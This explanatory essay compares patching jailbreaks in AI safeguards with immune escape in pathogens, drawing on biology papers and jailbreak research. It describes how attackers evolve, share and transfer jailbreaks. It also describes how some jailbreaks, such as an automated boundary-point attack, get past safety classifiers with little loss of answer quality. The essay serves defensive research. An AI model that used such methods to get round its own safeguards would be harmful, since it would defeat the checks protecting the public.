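# Does patching AI safeguards give lasting protection, or does it select for new attacks?

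## What a jailbreak patch is, and what immune escape is

A safeguard is any measure a company uses to try to stop its public AI models from helping with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or the making of weapons. Some users look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that make its safeguards fail. A patch is a change that a developer makes to a safeguard after learning of a jailbreak.

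A patch may give lasting protection, or attackers may find another attack that works. Infectious diseases show a similar pattern. A population becomes immune to a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease), and later a changed form of the pathogen spreads among people who were immune to the old one. Some pathogens do this every few years. Others have hardly done it in decades of vaccination, and biologists can explain part of the difference. Few writers on AI safety have examined in any detail whether these explanations also apply to attacks on AI models.

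### How developers protect a deployed model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of text, and some of what it learns is dangerous. The innermost layer of protection is in the model itself. After the initial training, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests it should refuse. Developers also use adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes this as constructing attacks that make the model misbehave, then training the model to handle them properly. Adversarial training needs specific examples of failure, so it tends to follow the attackers' discoveries.

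Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that read requests, answers or both, and block the harmful ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, explains how it decides what a classifier should block. Classifiers err in both directions, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then lands inside the margin, among requests that would have done little damage anyway. The margin also means that users have more harmless requests blocked, which are called false positives.

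The outer layer covers accounts and longer periods. A developer can analyse past conversations for patterns of misuse and restrict or close suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, lists much the same layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats.

Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice is usually covered by another. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would get through all three. But the requirement that misses be unrelated is hard to meet, because an attacker who tests prompts against the whole system is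 looking for prompts that every layer misses.

### What a developer can change after a report

A developer can patch each layer in a different way. It can train the model to refuse the reported jailbreak. It can retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of its model Fable 5. It can also change how it treats accounts. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model refuses them a wider range of borderline requests. It has also given its monitoring of high-risk users more context.

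OpenAI also keeps the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and reruns them to check that its safeguards still work against them. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it catches cases where a new fix undoes an old one. It can't reveal attacks that nobody has tried yet, so OpenAI looks for those with new red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

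The more a jailbreak unlocks, the more it matters. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which release a specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that each unlock a wide range of harmful tasks.

### How pathogens escape immunity

An antibody recognises a virus by binding to one small part of it, called an epitope. The immune cells that recognise infected tissue also bind to epitopes. Infection or vaccination leaves a person with antibodies and immune cells that fit certain epitopes and stop the pathogen the next time it arrives.

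Pathogens copy themselves imperfectly, so a large population of them always contains slightly different forms. A few of these forms have a changed epitope that existing antibodies bind to less well. This change gives the pathogen an advantage only if people are immune to the old form. When many people are, the changed form can infect people whom the old form cannot, and its share of all infections grows. This is called immune escape, and the changed form is called an escape variant. In influenza, such changes build up gradually, a process known as antigenic drift.

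An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a variant can replace the old form of an infection. Suppose each case leads to two more when nobody is immune, and three quarters of the population become immune. The old form can now infect only the remaining quarter, so each case leads to an average of half a new case, and the old form dwindles. A variant that can also infect half of the immune people leads to 1.25 new cases per case, so it grows. If there was one case of the variant for every thousand of the old form at the start, the variant accounts for about nine in ten cases after ten rounds of infection.

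In that example, the variant already existed before people became immune, and immunity changed which form did better. Selection among existing variants is a separate process from the production of new ones. Copying errors produce new variants whether or not the host is immune, and each infection is another chance for one to appear. A vaccine that prevents infections therefore reduces the number of new variants, even though it favours any that can escape it. If the population in the example had contained no variant, and none had arisen in time, the infection would have died out.

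The same distinction applies, by analogy, to jailbreaks. When a developer patches one jailbreak, others already exist, some on public lists and some held privately. Attackers can switch to one of these (selection) or invent a new one (production). Red-teaming can in principle find the existing alternatives beforehand, so that one round of patching covers them together. Protection against new jailbreaks depends on how quickly and easily attackers can invent them.

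Biologists call a change in a pathogen vaccine resistance only if pressure from the vaccine drove it, which excludes changes that would have happened without vaccination. By that standard, a new jailbreak that appears after a patch is not yet evidence that patching selects for new attacks, because someone might have found it without the patch.

### Three outcomes of a patch

For the attackers who relied on a jailbreak, a patch can turn out in three ways:

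- (a) The attack stops and nothing replaces it.
- (b) An escape variant replaces it at about the same cost to the attacker.
- (c) An escape variant replaces it at a higher cost.

"Escape variant" here covers both a reworked version of the old jailbreak and a different jailbreak that does the same job. "Cost" covers money, time, skill, failed attempts and lost accounts. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks helps separate some of these costs. Two of its four measures are discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique, and the effort needed to turn a technique the attacker already has into a working attack. These two can change independently. A jailbreak that took specialists months to find takes almost no effort to obtain once somebody publishes it, so a rise in cost that depends on the difficulty of discovery can disappear in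 a day.

The scale's other two measures concern what the attacker gets: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, and how many different tasks it works for. Any estimate of an attacker's effort should account for the number of tasks. Suppose a patch removes a universal jailbreak and attackers replace it with narrow ones that are each just as easy to find. An attacker whose plan has ten steps may now need ten jailbreaks instead of one, which takes more work overall.

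Outright success is the hardest outcome to confirm, because when no replacement attack appears, there may be none, nobody may have looked hard enough, or someone may have found one and kept it secret.

A replacement jailbreak that takes more time, skill or money counts as partial durability because attackers differ in how much of these they have. If the old jailbreak took an amateur an afternoon and the new one takes an expert several weeks, the safeguard still works against the amateur. Longer searches also produce more failed attempts, which give account monitoring more to detect. The durability is only partial because the best-equipped attackers remain, and they may be the ones who matter where a single success could do enormous harm. If the replacement is about as easy as the old jailbreak, the patch only delays attackers for the time they need to switch.

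### Two views of patching

The case against patching comes from computer security. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers patch the particular mechanism of an attack and leave many similar ones open. They think defenders are losing an arms race and cannot stay ahead while new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences. A jailbreak is a piece of text, and bloggers with few resources keep lists of working ones, while a defence takes substantial effort and tends not to generalise to other kinds of attack. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled designs, such as strictly separating a system's instructions from users' text, or mathematically bounding the probability of harm.

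The argument relies largely on two precedents. The first is software security, where errors in how programs handle memory make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Decades of defensive work on the languages that permit these errors had little success. The lasting remedies were to write in languages that rule the errors out, or to verify the code formally at great expense. The second precedent is image recognition, where researchers discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make an AI system misclassify it. Nobody had found a satisfactory long-term defence after about 9,000 papers.

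The precedents only partly fit jailbreaks. Attackers in the image research could generally inspect the inner workings of the system, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot. Williams-King and colleagues also report that one short phrase defeated the instructions given to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024. This was a striking failure to patch, so it offers little evidence about how long a patch lasts once a developer makes one. The paper is also about fine-tuning, the layer inside the model. Its point about price could apply to classifiers and account monitoring, but the paper does not test this.

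NIST, the US government's standards institute, took a more hopeful view of patching in June 2026. Its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev has proved that no finite set of guardrails stops every adversarial prompt, so attackers will always have something left to find. He still recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to block the attacks it finds, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources" and most attackers give up.

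The supporting argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is that prompts that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. This is a good reason to expect a patch to inconvenience anyone who depends on old prompts. It does not establish that the next prompt will be harder to find than the last one, so attackers may be able to replace a blocked prompt with no more effort than before. Vassilev describes increasing that effort as a goal but offers no measurements of it.

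*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that developers' work has significantly increased the effort needed to get round safeguards, but that human experts and attack algorithms can still do it consistently. Together, these findings suggest that new attacks replace old ones but take more effort, although the findings concern developers' work on robustness as a whole, not patches specifically. Bengio and colleagues, however, mention some evidence that circumventing safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. Their examples are attacks that tamper with a model's training, which a patch against a jailbreak would not be expected to stop. Circumvention could also become relatively cheaper even as attackers' costs rise, if defenders' costs rise faster.

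Both camps judge a defence by how much work it makes for attackers. They disagree about whether a long series of patches increases that work, and a simplified model suggests why each could be right in different circumstances. If a thousand equally useful jailbreaks were scattered among all possible prompts, and an attacker tried prompts at random, the average length of the search would be inversely proportional to the number of jailbreaks that still worked. A narrow patch that closed one of the thousand would lengthen the search by about 0.1%, which no attacker would notice. Closing one of the last two would double it, and so would a broad patch that closed five hundred of the thousand. Real attackers start from whatever worked recently instead of searching at random, so how hard the next jailbreak is to find depends mostly on whether the patch also covered close variants of the old one.

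## Why measles vaccine has lasted and influenza vaccine has not

Pathogens have escaped some medical defences but not others. Six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it. The measles vaccine, introduced in 1963, still works. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, argue that this difference arises mostly because vaccines act before the pathogen has multiplied and trigger immune responses to many parts of it at once.

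### How long drugs and vaccines last

Kennedy and Read compared the time from introduction to the first detection of resistance for antimicrobial drugs, the vaccines on the standard US schedule, and the smallpox vaccine. Resistance to drugs commonly appeared within five to ten years. Kennedy and Read knew of resistance to only three human vaccines, those against hepatitis B, pneumococcus and whooping cough. Most of the others had protected people for decades. Smallpox died out before any strain emerged that could spread among vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read marked influenza separately because the virus keeps changing even where nobody vaccinates.

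Whether a pathogen is a bacterium or a virus doesn't explain the difference. Influenza and herpes viruses developed resistance to drugs within a few years of the drugs' approval, while several vaccines against bacteria have met no resistance.

Vaccine resistance may seem rarer than drug resistance partly because it is harder to detect and confirm, whereas a laboratory test can usually settle whether a microbe resists a drug (Kennedy and Read, 2018, *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern*). Still, some vaccines have kept diseases under control for decades, so any unnoticed resistance to them can hardly have done much damage.

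A more serious difficulty is that vaccines exist mainly for the pathogens that were easiest to vaccinate against. Developers have struggled to make vaccines for HIV, hepatitis C and malaria because these pathogens vary so much. Kennedy and Read consider this bias and reply that their two features would explain it too, since candidate vaccines without those features would fail early. This reply defends their mechanism, but it also implies that successful vaccines are a poor guide to how long a vaccine against an arbitrary pathogen would last.

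### Acting before the pathogen multiplies

An infection usually starts with a few virus particles or bacteria, which multiply to huge numbers by the time the patient feels ill. Doctors mostly prescribe drugs at that point, when a resistant form may already be present among the copies and the patient may already be infectious. A vaccinated person has immunity beforehand, so the pathogen population never grows as large. In animal experiments that Kennedy and Read cite, vaccination lowered the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria 100- to 100,000-fold and the amount of measles virus at least 1,000-fold. A smaller population makes fewer copying errors and so produces fewer variants.

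Early action also gives selection less opportunity. Suppose treatment clears the ordinary form of a pathogen in three days and a slightly resistant variant in five. If treatment starts when the patient is already infectious, the variant has two more days to infect other people, and it spreads at the expense of the ordinary form. If immunity clears both forms before either can infect anyone else, the variant's slight resistance gives it no advantage.

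The drug zidovudine illustrates both situations. HIV routinely evolves resistance when doctors give infected people zidovudine alone, but taking it just after an accidental exposure cut health workers' risk of infection fivefold. If resistant strains already circulate, however, preventive use helps them spread by holding back their competitors.

### Several targets at once

A drug often blocks one step in one chemical pathway, whereas a vaccine exposes the immune system to many epitopes. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the vaccine's active ingredient, and these differ from person to person. A variant that escapes one person's antibodies may therefore be stopped by the next person's, which would slow its spread.

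A textbook calculation shows how much the number of targets matters. Let N be the number of copies of the pathogen, and m the probability that a copy carries a change that escapes a given target. Suppose there are n targets, immunity to any one of them is enough to stop the pathogen, and escapes from different targets are independent. The expected number of copies that escape all the targets is then N × mⁿ. The table gives this number for N = one billion and m = one in a million. Its last column adds a hypothetical single change that defeats every target at once and occurs in one copy in a hundred million.

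| Targets | Expected escape variants if targets are independent | Expected escape variants with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 0.001 | about 10 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | about 10 |

A virus population is almost certain to contain a variant that escapes one target, but only about one population in a thousand would contain a variant that escapes two independent targets. If a vaccine also acts early and keeps the population a thousand times smaller, the expected number of variants that escape both targets falls from one per thousand populations to one per million.

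The last column shows why independence matters. Escape through the shared weakness is a hundred times rarer than escape from a single target, but with two targets it accounts for nearly all the escape variants, so adding a third gains almost nothing. A vaccine against a bacterial disease of farmed fish may be a real example. Kennedy and Read attributed outbreaks in vaccinated fish to single genetic changes that each evaded several of the vaccine's effects at once, though they later reported that the experimental evidence was mixed.

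Independence also fails when a pathogen can escape the targets one at a time. The formula assumes that a copy needs all its changes at once, which is nearly impossible. But if a copy that escapes one target already does better than its rivals, it multiplies to a billion copies, and about 1,000 of those will also escape the second target.

Treatment of HIV and tuberculosis depends on stopping resistance from evolving inside the patient. Doctors give several drugs together, so that a microbe resistant to one still dies from the others. Kennedy and Read report that these combinations have improved outcomes largely by preventing such resistance, provided that patients take all their drugs as prescribed. HIV quickly becomes resistant in patients who don't. If a lapse leaves only one drug active, the virus has to escape only that drug, and the resistant virus then needs fewer further changes to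 escape the rest.

The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for measles. Kennedy (2026), in *Developing monoclonal antibody therapies for measles could lead to adverse pathogen evolution*, assumes ten billion virus particles in each infected person, a probability of 9 in 100,000 for each change, and five changes needed to escape the vaccine. An escape variant would then arise once in about 17 billion infections. Each change the virus already has makes escape about 11,000 times more likely. With one change already in place, an escape variant would arise once in about 1.5 million infections, which is fewer than the number of measles cases in the world each year.

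Kennedy uses the calculation to argue against treating measles with antibodies that each bind a single target, because the virus could easily escape this treatment and would then be one step closer to escaping the vaccine. He calls the model a worst case. It ignores any harm the changes do to the virus and the chance that a new variant dies out before it spreads. The general point that a narrow defence can weaken a broad one if both rely on the same targets does not depend on these simplifications.

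### Measles and influenza

Measles and influenza viruses copy themselves with similarly high error rates, so the supply of variants does not explain why only the measles vaccine has lasted. *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* traces the vaccine to a virus that researchers cultivated from a patient in 1954. Two doses still give 97% protection. All vaccine strains belong to one genetic family of the virus, yet vaccination protects against every known family. According to *Constraints on the Genetic and Antigenic Variability of Measles Virus*, the overwhelming majority of cases in countries with high vaccination coverage occur in people who are unvaccinated or have missed a dose. Measles returns where vaccination lapses, and no variant has emerged that can keep spreading through a highly vaccinated population.

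*Co-dominant neutralizing epitopes make anti-measles immunity resistant to viral evolution* (Greaney, Welsh and Bloom, 2021) explains that antibodies against influenza concentrate on one or a few dominant epitopes, so a single change can cut their effect tenfold or more. Antibodies against measles target many epitopes of similar importance, and the virus must change at least five of them before the antibodies lose much of their power. Changing one target removes 90% of a defence that gets 90% of its strength from that target, but only a fifth of a defence that relies equally on five.

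Influenza virus also tolerates more change than measles virus. The surface protein that influenza antibodies recognise still works after many alterations. The corresponding measles protein tolerates fewer, and the combinations of changes that would escape immunity badly damage the virus. Greaney and colleagues do not think this explains everything, since measles virus can escape a single antibody in the laboratory. Measles immunity seems to last because any one change helps the virus only a little and many changes together harm it badly.

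Covid-19 tested this reasoning. Antibodies against the virus concentrated on few targets, as with influenza, and the virus drifted. Early in the pandemic, some people had expected it to stay stable, like measles, because it corrects some of its copying errors and so changes more slowly than most viruses of its kind. Single-target antibody treatments fared worse than the vaccines. Kennedy notes that every such treatment with emergency authorisation left the market soon after its introduction because the virus had evolved.

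Influenza would drift even without a vaccine, because most people acquire some immunity from infection. Manufacturers must therefore keep updating the vaccine to match forecasts of the coming strains. The vaccine's short life is good evidence that immunity to influenza is narrow, but poor evidence that vaccination selects for new strains.

### Narrow and leaky vaccines

In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020), Kennedy and Read expanded the two features to three. A durable vaccine induces immune responses to several targets, suppresses the pathogen's growth and stops transmission, and protects against every type of the pathogen in circulation. To their knowledge, at least one of these features was missing in every documented case of vaccine resistance. They explained this small number of cases after the fact, so the pattern may partly reflect hindsight.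 They proposed testing it by measuring all three features in the blood samples and swabs that vaccine trials already collect, which would let researchers estimate the risk of resistance before a vaccine goes into use.

Whooping cough fits the pattern. The newer vaccines contain only a few of the bacterium's components and may not prevent infection or transmission. Strains that lack one of those components have spread, and doctors find them more than twice as often in vaccinated patients as in unvaccinated ones. Researchers disagree about how much this contributed to the disease's return.

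Hepatitis B fits the theory less well. Immunity from that vaccine depends almost entirely on one small target, and variants that could evade it appeared soon after the vaccine did. Yet by 2018 the frequency of these variants was stable or declining in vaccinated populations, and none had become a public health concern. Kennedy and Read suggest that escape may slow the virus's growth or transmission, or that a variant able to escape one person's immune response may fail against another's. A narrow defence makes an escape variant likely to arise, but the variant must still compete with other strains to spread.

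Their 2018 review also found that when resistance to a vaccine did evolve, most of the health benefit remained, whereas drug resistance can eliminate a treatment's benefit. One possible reason is that vaccines can still prevent serious illness after they stop preventing infection.

### When uncovered types take over

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that often lives harmlessly in children's noses and throats but can cause pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. It has more than 90 types, called serotypes, which differ in their outer coat. A vaccine licensed in 2000 reduced the seven types it covered, and other types took their place. Biologists call this serotype replacement. The other types didn't need to evolve, because they were already common.

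Kennedy and Read leave serotype replacement out of their explanation. They would not expect early action or multiple targets to prevent it, because the vaccine still works against the types it covers. But replacement can undo a vaccine's reduction in disease just as resistance can, and how much of that benefit is lost depends on how completely the new types replace the old.

Shares of cases can make replacement look more severe than it is, because they have to add up to 100%. If the types covered by a vaccine vanished and nothing else changed, the uncovered types' share would still rise sharply. *Effects of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine on Genotypic Penicillin Resistance and Serotype Changes* reports such shares from surveillance of children in Japan with invasive disease, in which the bacteria enter the blood or other normally sterile parts of the body. The seven covered types fell from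 73.3% of cases to 7.4% in 2013, while types outside the 7-, 13- and 23-type vaccines rose from 8.0% to 48.1%.

Per-capita rates avoid this problem. *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* followed children up to age 17 from 2002 to 2023. Uncovered types increased and then levelled off. The proportion of children who carried the bacterium stayed about the same, so replacement in the nose and throat was close to complete. Invasive disease nevertheless fell by 40%, from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000 children a year. Uncovered types increased less in invasive disease than in carriage, which suggests that they were less likely to cause invasive disease.

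Developers responded by broadening the vaccine. *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines* lists versions covering 10 and 13 types from 2009–10, 15 types in 2022 and 20 types in 2023. *Pneumococcal Meningitis in a Region of Northern Spain, 1993–2023* reports that while the seven-type vaccine was in use, meningitis from the six types later added to the 13-type vaccine roughly tripled. After the 13-type vaccine arrived, meningitis from those six types fell by about four fifths, and it disappeared among children under five. Meningitis from types outside the new vaccine kept rising. Each update reduced disease from the types it targeted but left a smaller problem that called for another update.

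Replacement is the closest biological parallel to attackers switching to a jailbreak they already have. If the parallel holds, a patch could reduce the harm attackers can do without reducing the number who get through. A developer who counted only successful jailbreaks would miss that improvement, just as a doctor who counted only children carrying the bacterium would miss the vaccine's benefit.

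### Marek's disease

Vaccinating chickens against Marek's disease led to a different problem. It is a viral disease that causes paralysis and tumours, and birds catch it by inhaling dust shed by infected birds. Farmers have vaccinated against it since 1970. The vaccines keep birds from falling ill, but vaccinated birds can still catch the virus and pass it on, so biologists call the vaccines leaky. Since vaccination began, the virus has become far more deadly to unvaccinated birds.

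A strain that kills its host within days has little time to spread, which normally keeps the deadliest strains rare. A leaky vaccine removes that limit by keeping the host alive and infectious. *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested this with five strains, some deadlier than others. The two deadliest killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before the birds had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains survived for weeks and shed several orders of magnitude more virus.

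The researchers then housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated companions. With either of the two deadliest strains, unvaccinated infected birds passed the virus to none of their companions, while vaccinated infected birds passed it to all of them, and all of those companions died. With a slightly less deadly strain, the companions caught the virus and died in both cases, but those housed with vaccinated birds caught it sooner.

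The experiments by Read and colleagues show that vaccination is enough to keep the deadliest strains in circulation today, but not that it produced them. There is also no evidence that these strains succeed by changing the epitopes that immunity recognises. Farming may have been the original cause. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points out that the disease had already become much more severe in the early 1960s, when farmers began to crowd large flocks together, and that the vaccines came in response.

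A leaky vaccine can also make the disease milder in unvaccinated birds. In *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, Bailey, Cheng and colleagues (2020) put more than 1,000 unvaccinated chickens in contact with infected birds. Almost all of them caught the virus, whether or not the infected birds were vaccinated. Of those that caught it from vaccinated birds, 53% developed signs of disease, compared with 98% of those that caught it from unvaccinated birds. Those infected by vaccinated birds were also much less likely to die. Vaccinated birds shed less virus, so the birds they infected received a smaller dose. These findings are compatible with the 2015 results because Bailey and colleagues chose a less deadly strain, which unvaccinated birds could easily pass on. A leaky vaccine can reduce the harm from a strain that would have spread anyway,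 and can also allow a strain to spread that would otherwise have died out.

Researchers disagree about how far the Marek's result applies to other diseases. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, think such outcomes are probably uncommon, mainly because the theory requires that host deaths limit transmission. Many human respiratory infections kill about one patient in a thousand or fewer. Even if deaths rose tenfold, such a virus would lose only about 1% of its hosts, so a vaccine that prevented deaths would remove hardly any restraint on its virulence. They add that pathogens under pressure from drugs or immunity usually evolve to evade the defence rather than to grow faster. Evasion makes the vaccine less useful but does not make the disease worse for unvaccinated people.

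Bull and Antia also list peculiarities of chicken farming: birds live crowded together, farmers slaughter them young, the virus survives in dust after its host has died, and many farms vaccinate nearly every bird. They say they have no firm explanation of why this virus became so deadly when human viruses targeted by leaky vaccines did not. Vaccination has remained worthwhile even in chickens. Kennedy and Read report that US losses from the disease kept falling after the more dangerous strains appeared, and that vaccinated birds infected with those strains fare better than unvaccinated birds infected with the older ones.

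Wider use of a leaky vaccine might make escape more likely. *Breakthrough infections and incomplete vaccine efficacy drive pathogen immune escape* (Kim and Shim, 2026) models whooping cough, treating every infection as an opportunity for escape and counting infections in vaccinated people double because their immunity favours escape variants. In the model, preventing infection reduced these opportunities most. If the vaccine did little to prevent either infection or symptoms, vaccinating everyone could raise them to as much as twice the level without vaccination. That doubling comes directly from the assumed weight, so the model can't be used to estimate the real size of the effect. It does give reason to worry when many people have a defence that selects for escape but does little to reduce the number of infections.

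### Conditions for durability

These cases suggest seven conditions under which a defence should last. The biologists were not writing about AI, so applying the conditions to safeguards is an extrapolation. The tests are proposals, and in each, "attack" means an attempted jailbreak.

1. The safeguard acts before attackers have had many tries. A developer can count how many attempts red-teamers make before it restricts their accounts, and see whether a lower limit reduces the number of working attacks they find.

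2. Protection is spread over several barriers. A developer can switch off one layer at a time in a test system and measure the attack success rate. If removing a single layer lets most attacks through, the protection resembles immunity to influenza more than immunity to measles.

3. The barriers fail independently. A developer can measure how often attacks get past each layer alone, multiply those rates, and compare the result with the share of attacks that gets past all the layers together. A much higher share would reveal a common weakness, and adding more layers with the same weakness would help little.

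4. Partial success gives an attacker nothing to build on. Testers can compare red-teamers who learn which layer stopped them with others who see only that the attempt failed. If the better-informed group succeeds much sooner, attackers who can get the same information can defeat the layers one by one.

5. The safeguard covers the attacks that already exist. After a patch, a developer can run a large stock of known jailbreaks, including many that it did not use to make the patch, and measure how many still work.

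6. Escape is costly. Testers can compare the answers that attackers get before and after a patch, and the effort each successful attack takes. If new attacks yield less accurate answers or work for fewer tasks, the patch has reduced the harm even though it has not stopped every attack.

7. A successful attack does not spread. Testers can try a working jailbreak from other accounts, on other models and some weeks later. If it works everywhere, one attacker's discovery serves all the others, and the safeguard lacks the variety that makes one person's immunity differ from another's.

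## How attackers on AI systems differ from pathogens

The seven conditions come from viruses and bacteria, so they apply to AI only as far as attackers resemble pathogens. The biology relies on five premises: variation is undirected, variants spread from host to host, escape reduces the pathogen's fitness (its ability to multiply and spread), hosts differ in their immunity, and nobody can recall an immune system and replace it. AI researchers have measured several corresponding features of jailbreaks, mostly without biology in mind, so the comparison is an inference from their results.

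### Attackers design their variants

Viral mutations arise whether or not they help the virus, whereas people who write jailbreaks revise their prompts when a model refuses. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online, describes a Discord account whose owner refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5 to newer models. AI agents can now do part of this work, so new variants take less effort to produce.

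Attackers' ability to design their attacks matters most where protection depends on several barriers. A virus can accumulate escape mutations one at a time only if each one helps it spread. An attacker, however, can work for weeks on a prompt that still fails, keep the parts that got past one layer, and combine them with parts that other people found. Several independent barriers are still harder to pass than one, but AI security can't rely on the tiny probabilities that protect the measles vaccine.

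People design jailbreak variants, whereas pathogens vary blindly, but selection still determines which variants become common. *Do Anything Now* grouped jailbreak prompts into 131 families by the similarity of their text. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these appeared in an average of two online sources over 42 days. The larger families averaged seven sources and 208 days. The study attributes this difference to users sharing and reworking prompts that work, while other prompts soon vanish.

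### Jailbreaks spread among attackers

A virus multiplies inside one host and then infects the next, but a jailbroken model usually passes nothing on to other models. People spread jailbreaks by publishing them and trying them on other models.

In 2023, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later, according to *Do Anything Now*. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing site to simulate which prompts people were using, and one jailbreak after another rose to dominate the daily sample. This pattern resembles the succession of influenza strains, but it shows changes in popularity rather than in what worked, because *JailbreaksOverTime* assumed that people choose prompts largely by their votes.

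Many jailbreaks also work on models that the jailbreaks' inventors never tried. The most effective prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded more than 90% of the time on each of four models from other developers, although one of those models answered most forbidden questions without any jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models resist jailbreaks, found that several attacks succeeded more often on a second model than on the one they were made for. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is on the first model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally.

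Jailbreaks spread, but patching nearly all models does not protect the rest the way herd immunity would. When nearly everyone is immune to measles, the few who are not are fairly safe, because the virus has to pass from person to person and seldom reaches them. An attacker can go straight to an unpatched model.

### What escape costs

A change that hides a virus from the immune system may also damage the virus. Some HIV variants that escape immune cells copy themselves less well. *Antibody-Dependent Cellular Cytotoxicity and NK Cell-Driven Immune Escape in HIV Infection* reports that the changes sometimes revert after the virus infects a new person. Without the immune response that favoured them, these changes slow the virus's copying and bring it no benefit.

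Whether escape is worth having depends on how many people are immune. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* compares two variants of the same virus. One spreads more easily by a proportion ρ but cannot infect immune people. The other has no such advantage but can infect a proportion η of them. If a share φ of the population is immune to the old form and everyone else is susceptible, the first variant's advantage is proportional to ρ(1 − φ) and the second's to ηφ. The two are equal when

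φ = ρ / (η + ρ).

Suppose immunity fully blocks the original strain of a pathogen. An escape variant spreads 20% less than the original among people without immunity, but it spreads among immune people at half the rate the original does among people without immunity. The variant does better overall once about 29% of people are immune. Attackers face a similar tradeoff, because an elaborate jailbreak is worth the effort only after safeguards have blocked the simple ones.

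The closest equivalent to lost fitness for a jailbreak is a worse answer from the model. Few people can judge whether instructions for something dangerous are correct, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the models' answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model usually gets 90 questions in 100 right but only 45 when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often.

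Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models using multiple-choice science questions. The least capable model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum reasoning. Across all the models, accuracy fell nearly twice as much on questions that needed the most reasoning as on those that mainly tested recall.

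Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce answer quality more. Earlier, *Do Anything Now* reported that jailbreak prompts were longest in the three months of 2023 when OpenAI released ChatGPT updates with better security. Together, these findings suggest that safeguards push many attackers towards jailbreaks that give them worse answers.

An attack can evade safeguards without making the model much less accurate. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got 92–100% of a small set of harmful requests past Anthropic's classifier and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The models' answers were just as good under versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier. Some elaborate jailbreaks by other methods also evaded the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about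 a third. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse when they argue that a model is safe.

Their figures may understate how much performance a real attacker would lose. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the one that scored best. An attacker who does not know the right answers could not choose as well without first practising on harmless questions. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so the loss may be greater on long projects than on single questions. The tests also covered only one company's models. Most jailbreaks do seem to reduce performance, as escape often reduces HIV's fitness, but the loss shrinks as models improve, and the attack that developers have most reason to fear causes hardly any.

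### One model, millions of users

Differences between hosts can slow a pathogen down. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies and found that diversity does protect host populations, though the amount of protection varied widely. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* notes that the link Gibson and Nguyen found between diversity and the size of epidemics was not statistically significant. Vaccination might create diversity deliberately. In a model in *Mosaic vaccination*, giving people different vaccines often worked better than giving everyone the same one if the pathogen evolved during the epidemic, but mixing vaccines made no difference if they were weak.

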